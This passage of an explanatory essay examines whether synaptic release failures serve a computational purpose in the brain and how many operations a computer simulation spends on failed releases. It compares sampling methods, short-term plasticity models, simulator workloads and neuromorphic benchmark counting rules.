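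This network remembered the first pair better than an ordinary network did. Its average accuracy over all five pairs was also higher than that of two established methods for preventing forgetting, elastic weight consolidation and Bayesian gradient descent. Across a wider set of tests, it did about as well as Bayesian gradient descent and at least as well as elastic weight consolidation.

The researchers tested what P itself contributed by training a version in which the learned probabilities still controlled the learning rates but every synapse released half the time. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on the digit pairs and by 5.6 points on a series of tasks with differently scrambled images.

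Letting P vary between synapses therefore helped. But synapses failed at random in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show that failures helped. Elastic weight consolidation also protects important synapses, using a stored measure of each one's importance and no random failures. This result is a reason to include in a tally an extra stored number per synapse and the work of updating it during learning, but it isn't a reason to add a random draw for every arriving spike.

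In *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024) treated randomness as a consequence of saving energy. Their network also learned to read MNIST digits, with two hidden layers of 100 units and about 89,000 synapses. The strength of each synapse varied randomly around an average, and training balanced accuracy against the energy needed to make the synapses more precise. The group tried four possible sources of that energy use: pumping out calcium, maintaining vesicle membranes, holding vesicles in place and transporting them.

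Under all four, the network became less accurate as the noise increased. It lost less accuracy when each synapse could have its own noise level, because training then kept the noise low where it would do the most harm. Synapses with more active inputs also became less noisy, and noisier synapses learned faster. Recordings from animals show both patterns.

Since noise only reduced accuracy, a computer that needs no extra resources for precision would do better without it. That supports averaging, which takes one addition per arrival. However, the noise in this network followed a normal distribution, which imitates release failures poorly. At a P of 0.2, the standard deviation of a contact's effect is twice its average. A normal distribution that wide would make an excitatory synapse act as an inhibitory one on about 31% of spikes, whereas a failure never reverses a synapse's effect.

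### Failures as a source of random samples

Malkin and colleagues found that the pattern of noise in their network resembled Bayesian inference, in which a system tracks its uncertainty and updates its estimates as evidence arrives. A synapse that had received little evidence about its correct strength would vary more. They suggest that either the brain uses this variability to represent uncertainty, or the pattern only looks Bayesian because it saves energy.

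If the brain uses the variability, averaging would remove something it needs. McKee, Crandell and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Synaptic Failure Enables Sampling from Posterior Predictive Distributions in the Brain*, show how synaptic failures could provide useful variability. Their network receives one number and predicts another. When several answers are possible, it should give each one as often as that answer is likely to be right. The network has 81 input neurons and 81 output neurons, which compete so that the output neuron with the strongest input wins. Synaptic failure is the network's only source of randomness.

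The group worked out what P each synapse should have:

P = the synapse's strength / (its strength + the strengths of all weaker synapses from the same input)

With three possible answers and synapses of strength 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formula gives release probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The strongest synapse transmits half the time, and its answer is chosen whenever it does. The second answer is chosen only if the first synapse fails and the second transmits, which happens on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of trials. The third answer is chosen on the remaining 20%. Each answer is therefore chosen with a probability equal to its synapse's strength, whereas a network with averaged synapses would give the first answer every time.

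McKee and colleagues also multiplied P by a factor that depends on how much evidence each synapse has received, so that predictions vary more where data are scarce. They trained the network on 20,000 simulated pairs of numbers and had it make 1,000 predictions for each input. In the test with known spreads, the spread of its predictions closely matched the spread in the data.

Most of the release probabilities were below 20%, close to many estimates for real synapses. That is weak evidence, though, because the values depend on how many output neurons compete.

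A bigger problem is that the formula is exact only when a single input neuron is active. The group suspects that no fixed set of probabilities would always work for several active inputs, and uses an approximation. To get exact results, synapses might have to change P rapidly as the input changes, which is the kind of complex control that De Schutter thinks is possible.

Even if the brain does sample in this way, a computer could do the same with fewer random draws. In the example, a single random number between 0 and 1 could choose among the three answers with the right odds. The program's answers must be random, but it may not need a separate draw at every synapse. Counting arrivals would then overstate the number of draws, possibly by a large factor.

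### Learning from a failure

In 2003, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung proposed a more direct use for failures. He suggested that synapses learn by trial and error, using a reward signal that reaches all of them. A synapse becomes more likely to release if a reward follows a release, and more likely to fail if a reward follows a failure. He showed in simulations that networks of spiking neurons could learn this way.

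A simple version of such a rule shows how much the failures matter. After each reward, the synapse's tendency to release goes up by 1 − P if it released, and down by P if it failed. (Tendency here means the logarithm of the odds of release, and a learning rate scales the steps.) Say that P is 0.2, and that a reward follows 60% of releases and 50% of failures. Out of 1,000 arrivals:

| Outcome | Arrivals | Rewarded | Change per reward | Total change |
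|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 200 | 120 | +0.8 | +96 |
| Failure | 800 | 400 | −0.2 | −80 |

The table keeps P fixed while adding up the changes. The total is +16, so the synapse correctly becomes more likely to release. If the reward rates were swapped, the total would be −16. A synapse that learned only from its releases would become more likely to release in both cases, even when releasing made a reward less likely. Failures therefore count as operations under this rule. They account for 400 of the 520 updates, and a count of releases would miss them all.

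Averaged synapses couldn't learn by this rule, because they respond the same way to every arrival and so have no successes and failures to compare. But a computer can learn in other ways. The Zurich group and Malkin and colleagues both trained their digit networks with backpropagation, which calculates how a change to each synapse would affect the error. A computer could also learn with random synapses and average them afterwards, though the averaged network would then need to be tested to make sure it still worked. Seung's proposal is therefore a reason to count every arrival in a faithful simulation of learning, but not in every program that does the same tasks.

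### Testing the choice in real neurons

All of these networks are simulations, and none shows that failures serve any of these purposes in real synapses. A direct test would require replacing the random contacts in a living brain with reliable ones of the same average strength and checking whether the animal still behaved normally, which nobody can do.

Even the equivalent test on one neuron is difficult. De Schutter told Open Philanthropy that researchers have no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a particular pattern of inputs across its branches. They can't image all the inputs to one cell. They can use a laser to activate chosen contacts in a slice, but only excitatory ones and only one at a time.

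Simple neuron models predict a cell's spikes very accurately when researchers inject a varying current into the cell body. But the injected current bypasses the synapses, so this success gives little evidence about whether modeling synapses by their average behavior would be good enough.

The dynamic clamp that Harris and colleagues used to vary synaptic strength could provide a partial test. Researchers could give the same cell simulated inputs that fail at random, then inputs with the same average and no failures, and compare its spikes. This would show how much averaging changes one cell's output, but not whether the rest of the brain uses the difference.

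## What a failed release costs a computer

A program that reproduces release failures does some work whenever a spike reaches a contact, and more whenever the contact releases transmitter. One formula covers both:

operations per second = arrivals per second × (cost per arrival + m × cost per release)

Here m is the mean number of vesicles a contact releases per arriving spike. A failed release requires only the computation done for every arriving spike, while a successful one requires additional computation.

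If an arrival costs one operation and a release costs nothing extra, the formula gives an arrival count. If arrivals are free and each release costs one operation, it gives a release count. Most programs fall somewhere between, and small changes in how someone writes the program can move it a long way. (If a contact releases two vesicles and the program adds their combined effect in one step, P should replace m.)

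### One spike at 10,000 contacts

If a spike reaches 10,000 contacts, each with one release site and a release probability (P) of 0.2, about 2,000 of them release a vesicle. As in the earlier comparison, a program can either add the average effect at every contact or draw a random outcome at each one.

If P is the same everywhere, it can also skip straight to the next success. Yi, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Optimal Dynamic Subset Sampling*, give the standard formula for this, which uses a random number between 0 and 1:

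position of the next success = log(random number) / log(1 − P), rounded up

With P at 0.2, a random number of 0.4 gives 4.1, which rounds up to 5, so the next four contacts fail and the fifth releases transmitter.

| Method | Random draws | Additions | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the average at every contact | 0 | 10,000 | one addition |
| Draw an outcome at every contact | 10,000 | 2,000 | one draw |
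| Draw the position of the next success | 2,000 | 2,000 | nothing |

A draw takes more work than an addition, though. Suppose, for illustration, that generating a random number takes 4 operations, comparing it with P takes 1, and converting it into a position with a logarithm takes 15. Drawing at every contact then takes 52,000 operations in total and skipping to the next success takes 40,000, while averaging still takes 10,000. At a P of 0.05, skipping takes only 10,000 operations, while the total for drawing at every contact barely changes. Skipping is therefore most useful where contacts are very unreliable.

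A program can make fewer draws by cutting one 64-bit random number into eight pieces and using each piece to decide one contact, to a precision of 1 in 256. It would then need only 1,250 random numbers for the 10,000 contacts. Without this, drawing at every contact takes about 5 operations per arrival on these figures. That is several times the 1 FLOP at the low end of Carlsmith's range but far below the 100 at the high end, so his guess that randomness adds little computation looks reasonable for simple random release.

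### When contacts differ

The skipping formula fails if P differs between contacts, as it does in real synapses. Rejection sampling partly fixes this. The program picks candidates using a probability that is too high, then discards some at random to correct the excess.

Yi and colleagues keep the number of discarded candidates small by sorting the items into groups within which the probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. The program skips through each group using the top of the group's range as the probability, then accepts each candidate with probability P divided by that top value.

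Suppose half of the 10,000 contacts have a P between 0.25 and 0.5, averaging 0.3, and the other half have a P between 0.0625 and 0.125, averaging 0.1. The program picks 2,500 candidates from the first half and accepts 1,500. It picks 625 from the second half and accepts 500. That makes 2,000 releases from 3,125 candidates. At two draws per candidate, the program makes 6,250 draws instead of 10,000. Of the 8,000 failures, 6,875 require no draws and the other 1,125 require two each.

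No method can do much better than this. *Subset Sampling and Its Extensions* (2023) credits Karl Bringmann and Konstantinos Panagiotou with proving that the best possible running time grows in proportion to the expected number of successes, plus a constant. A program that works out which contacts release has to list them, so its minimum work depends on the number of releases, not the number of arrivals.

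A program that needs only each neuron's total input can sometimes get below that floor with the single random draw per neuron described earlier. Neftci, Pedroni and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines*, take that draw from a normal distribution. If the inputs that have just received a spike have weights w, the distribution has

mean = P × (sum of w)

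variance = P(1 − P) × (sum of w²)

They treat the approximation as valid when the expected numbers of successes and failures both exceed 5. At a P of 0.2, that requires more than 25 arrivals. A neuron with 10,000 contacts that each receive 0.1 to 1 spike per second takes 2.5 to 25 milliseconds to receive that many, so a simulation with one-millisecond steps would usually have too few arrivals per step for the approximation to hold.

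### Release that depends on recent spikes

The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter noted in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* that the chance of release depends on the recent spikes at that synapse, which a single addition per spike doesn't capture. He was unsure how many more FLOP it would take to include this, but thought it might not be many, because a synapse probably stores very little information about its past.

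The standard model of short-term plasticity supports him. Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram developed it in the late 1990s, and it stores only two changing numbers per contact, plus the time of the last spike. One is R, the share of the vesicle supply that is available. The other is u, the share of the available vesicles that a spike uses. In a contact that has rested for a long time, R is 1 and u is 0. When a spike arrives, a time Δ after the previous one, the program makes these updates in order:

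1. u ← u × e^(−Δ/τ_fac), because facilitation from earlier spikes has faded
2. u ← u + U × (1 − u), because the new spike lets in calcium
3. R ← 1 − (1 − R) × e^(−Δ/τ_rec), because the supply has partly recovered
4. release = u × R
5. R ← R − release

U is the share of the supply that a spike uses in a rested contact. The two time constants set how fast facilitation fades and how fast the supply recovers. If u stays fixed at U, the model reduces to the depletion formula that Testa-Silva and colleagues fitted to human and mouse connections.

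Suppose two spikes arrive 20 milliseconds apart at a rested contact, with τ_fac at 500 milliseconds and τ_rec at 200. If U is 0.2, the first spike releases 20% of the full supply and the second releases 29%. If U is 0.6, the first releases 60% and the second 38%. The same equations therefore describe both contacts that strengthen during a burst and contacts that weaken.

The five updates take 9 additions, subtractions and multiplications. Scaling the release by the contact's strength and adding it to the receiving cell takes 2 more. Calculating Δ and two exponentials adds 23, assuming 10 FLOP per exponential, for a total of 34 FLOP per arrival.

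A program can reuse much of this calculation for contacts on the same axon, because they all receive the same sequence of spikes. If the contacts have the same time constants, the program needs to calculate the exponentials only once per spike. If they also have the same U, u and R are identical at all of them.

| What the contacts have in common | FLOP per arrival | FLOP for a spike at 10,000 contacts |
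|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 | 340,000 |
| Both time constants | about 11 | about 110,000 |
| Both time constants and U | about 2 | about 20,000 |

All three values fall within the range of 1 to 100 low-precision FLOP per spike that Pearlmutter considered roughly right. They apply to the averaged version of the model, in which every arriving spike delivers a fraction u × R of the full effect and none fails outright. All of the FLOPs are therefore counted per arriving spike.

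Random release makes the supply at a contact harder to track, because it now depends on which spikes released transmitter there. With one release site, R is either 1 or 0. A program could recalculate P at every contact after every spike and then use rejection sampling, but this would save little. Yi and colleagues' method can change one item's probability in constant time, which is the best possible, but changing 10,000 probabilities still takes 10,000 updates.

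A program can avoid this when an axon's contacts share U and τ_fac. It calculates u once per spike for the whole axon. Whenever a contact releases its vesicle, the program draws the time at which the site will refill and stores it. At the next spike, it treats every site as full and gives each contact probability u of being a candidate, skipping directly from one candidate to the next. It then rejects any candidate whose site has not yet refilled. A failed release leaves the contact's vesicle or stored refill time unchanged, so the program doesn't need to update that contact's record.

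If u is 0.5 and 40% of the sites are full, P is 0.2. A spike at 10,000 contacts then produces 5,000 candidates, 2,000 of which have a vesicle to release. The program makes 5,000 draws to find the candidates, 5,000 checks of refill times, 2,000 draws of new refill times and 2,000 additions. Of the 8,000 failures, 5,000 require no computation and 3,000 require one draw and one check each.

This weakens the earlier argument that a simulation with short-term plasticity has to count every arrival. The simulation must model the effect of each failure correctly, but it can often do so without accessing the contact's data. The saving disappears if every contact has its own U and time constants, or if release also depends on the activity of neighbouring cells.

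### When a release costs more

So far we have counted each release as one addition to the receiving cell's input. Using Sarpeshkar's figure of 40 FLOP for the synaptic current would make the count much higher. He describes the calculation as a second-order filter lasting 20 milliseconds, which turns a brief input into a gradual rise and fall.

It isn't clear how he arrived at 40. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, is unsure of the details but thinks the number reflects the shape of the receiving cell's response over time (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*). He says a model without that shape would give the wrong output, because it matters that incoming spikes coincide and add up properly. One guess is that the 40 comes from 20 steps of one millisecond each, at two FLOP per step. Carlsmith reports that two of the experts he consulted thought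 a model could probably summarise these currents fairly easily or leave them out.

Suppose a program uses 1 operation to decide whether a contact releases transmitter and, if it does, another 41 for the addition and the filter. With a release probability P of 0.2 and one vesicle per release, the formula gives 1 + 0.2 × 41 = 9.2 operations per arriving spike. Counting the addition and the filter for every arriving spike, as Sarpeshkar does, would give 41, more than four times as many.

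Failures account for only 9% of the computation in this program. If a release required one addition, they would account for two thirds. Counting only releases is therefore a good approximation when a release requires much more computation than the decision that precedes it, but a poor one when both require the same amount.

Simulators usually avoid computing a separate filter for each release. If the currents at many contacts have the same time course, a program can add every release to one running total and filter the total. The model in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* has a single synaptic current per neuron. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) simulated a network the size of the human brain and kept four running totals per neuron, one for each receptor type.

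A shared filter runs at every time step whether or not anything arrives, so the formula needs another term:

operations per second = arrivals per second × (cost per arrival + m × cost per release) + neurons × steps per second × cost per step

A second-order filter takes about 4 FLOP per step, or 4,000 per second with one-millisecond steps. A neuron with one shared filter for each of four receptor types therefore needs 16,000 FLOP per second. At Carlsmith's firing rates, a neuron with 10,000 contacts and a P of 0.2 would have 200 to 2,000 releases per second, which would take 8,000 to 80,000 FLOP per second with separate filters. Sharing takes a fifth as much computation as separate filters at the upper rate, but twice as much at the lower rate.

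With a shared filter, each release again requires only one addition, so Sarpeshkar's figure no longer supports counting releases. But if a contact's position on the cell's branches matters, the program needs a separate total for each branch or stretch of branch.

### Where simulators spend their time

Lu and colleagues' simulation shows how much computing time can go to work that is done at every time step, regardless of how many neurons spike. They simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute at an average of about 7 spikes per neuron per second, 78.8 seconds at 15, and 118.8 seconds at 30. The running time less than doubled while the number of spikes more than quadrupled.

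A straight line through the first and last of these values implies about 49 seconds of work that doesn't depend on spikes, plus 2.3 seconds for each spike per second. If the trend continued down to 1 spike per second, arriving spikes would account for only about 5% of the running time, so whether failed releases took any computing time would hardly affect the total. But the model has at most 1,000 input synapses per neuron on average. If ten times as many synapses meant ten times the work per spike, the share would be about a third.

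The balance is quite different on SpiNNaker, which was built to simulate spiking neurons. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* assumes that, at the machine's design specifications of 1,000 synapses per neuron and one-millisecond steps, each processor core spends about 10% of its cycles updating neurons and 90% processing synapses. The cortical model had nearly 10,000 synapses per neuron and steps a tenth as long. The extra synapses multiplied the synaptic work by about ten, and the shorter steps did the same to the neuron updates, so synapses still took about 90% of the work. Since nearly all the work comes from spikes arriving at synapses, the computing time spent on each failed release matters a great deal.

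Memory and communication limited Lu and colleagues' simulation more than computation did, so arithmetic may not be the main burden of a failed release. Their hardware summed incoming spikes at only 2 to 5 billion FLOP per second, compared with about 73 billion for updating the running totals. They attribute the shortfall from the hardware's peak speed to sparse spikes, which prevent the processors from reading memory in efficient blocks.

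If fetching a contact's data takes longer than adding its weight, a program that fetches the data before finding that the contact fails saves almost no time. The skipping methods save more because they never fetch data for the contacts they skip.

Storing release probabilities also takes memory. SpiNNaker keeps each synapse in a 32-bit word, with 16 bits for the weight, 8 for the target neuron, 4 for the delay and 2 for the type of synapse. The remaining 2 bits can encode four values of P. The short-term plasticity model would also require storing u and R, as well as U and the time constants if these differ between contacts.

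### What chips and benchmarks count

On chips that use spikes, a synaptic operation or synaptic event usually means one spike transmitted through one synapse, according to *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (2019). On chips without spikes, the term means multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a total. The two are not equivalent, because it may take several spikes to convey as much as one multiplication.

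In practice, people calculate the number of spiking operations from the sender's side. The SpiNNaker comparison divides the energy used by the product of the number of spikes and the number of outgoing connections of the neurons that fired them. *SPEAR* (2025), a method for removing unneeded connections from spiking networks, uses the same product. *SpikeAid* (2026), a hearing aid design, multiplies the number of time steps by the average probability that an input neuron fires and by the numbers of input and output neurons. All of these methods count arrivals, so if one spike reached 10,000 random synapses and 8,000 failed, each would record 10,000 operations.

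Some engineers also count the work that doesn't depend on spikes. SpikeAid's tally includes one operation for each neuron at each time step, whether or not the neuron fires. *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (2022) counts an addition for each spike at each synapse, plus one multiplication and one addition per neuron per step for the voltage leak. These per-neuron operations correspond to the extra term in the formula above.

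Neftci and colleagues provide an early tally for synapses that do fail. Their network had 1,294 deterministic neurons and about 800,000 synapses, each of which transmitted a spike with a probability of 0.5. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits with an error rate of 4.4%, slightly lower than that of a comparable network with random neurons. To reach a given accuracy during learning, it needed no more synaptic operations than the other network needed multiplications.

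The group attributes this partly to the fact that "only active connections incur a SynOp" (synaptic operation). "Active" could describe every connection whose sending neuron has fired, or only those that then transmit the spike. With a transmission probability of 0.5, the second reading gives half as many operations as the first. The group adds that the random draw probably creates very little overhead, because the circuits further along don't have to switch on when a synapse fails. Some new memory devices are inherently random, so a chip made from them might not need to generate random numbers.

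But a failed release in this network still required computation during learning, because the synapse updated its weight whenever a spike arrived, even if it dropped the spike. Neftci and colleagues found that this sped up learning. Counting only releases would miss half of these updates.

Drawing random numbers only when a neuron spiked also saved many operations. The group built a second version of the network that did not use spikes, in which every connection needed a new random number at every step, whether or not its sender was active. This version needed as many multiplications as the network with random neurons, plus all those draws, and the group concluded that it could not compete on the number of operations. Random synapses also made artificial noise unnecessary, because the release failures provided the randomness. In the group's previous spiking network, each neuron had received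 noise equivalent to 1,000 extra spikes per second.

Benchmark rules have since become more explicit. *NeuroBench* (2023), a set of shared tests for brain-inspired computing, distinguishes two counts of operations. The "dense" count includes every connection, even when the weight or signal is zero. The "effective" count includes only operations in which both are non-zero. To obtain the effective count, the software sets all non-zero weights and signals to 1, runs the network and adds up the outputs.

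This rule clearly leaves out permanently removed connections, since their weights are zero. *Adaptively Pruned Spiking Neural Networks for Energy-Efficient Intracortical Neural Decoding* (2025) uses it this way to compare pruned networks that infer movements from recordings inside the cortex.

For synapses that fail at random, the effective count depends on how the programmer implements the failures. If the program sets the weights of failing synapses to zero before the software counts, the spike at 10,000 contacts counts as about 2,000 effective operations. If the program keeps the weights and discards the failed signals in a later step, the same spike counts as 10,000. Neither count includes the random draws, so with zeroed weights, a network that makes 10,000 draws to avoid 8,000 additions would appear to do a fifth of the work of one that adds the average signal at every contact.
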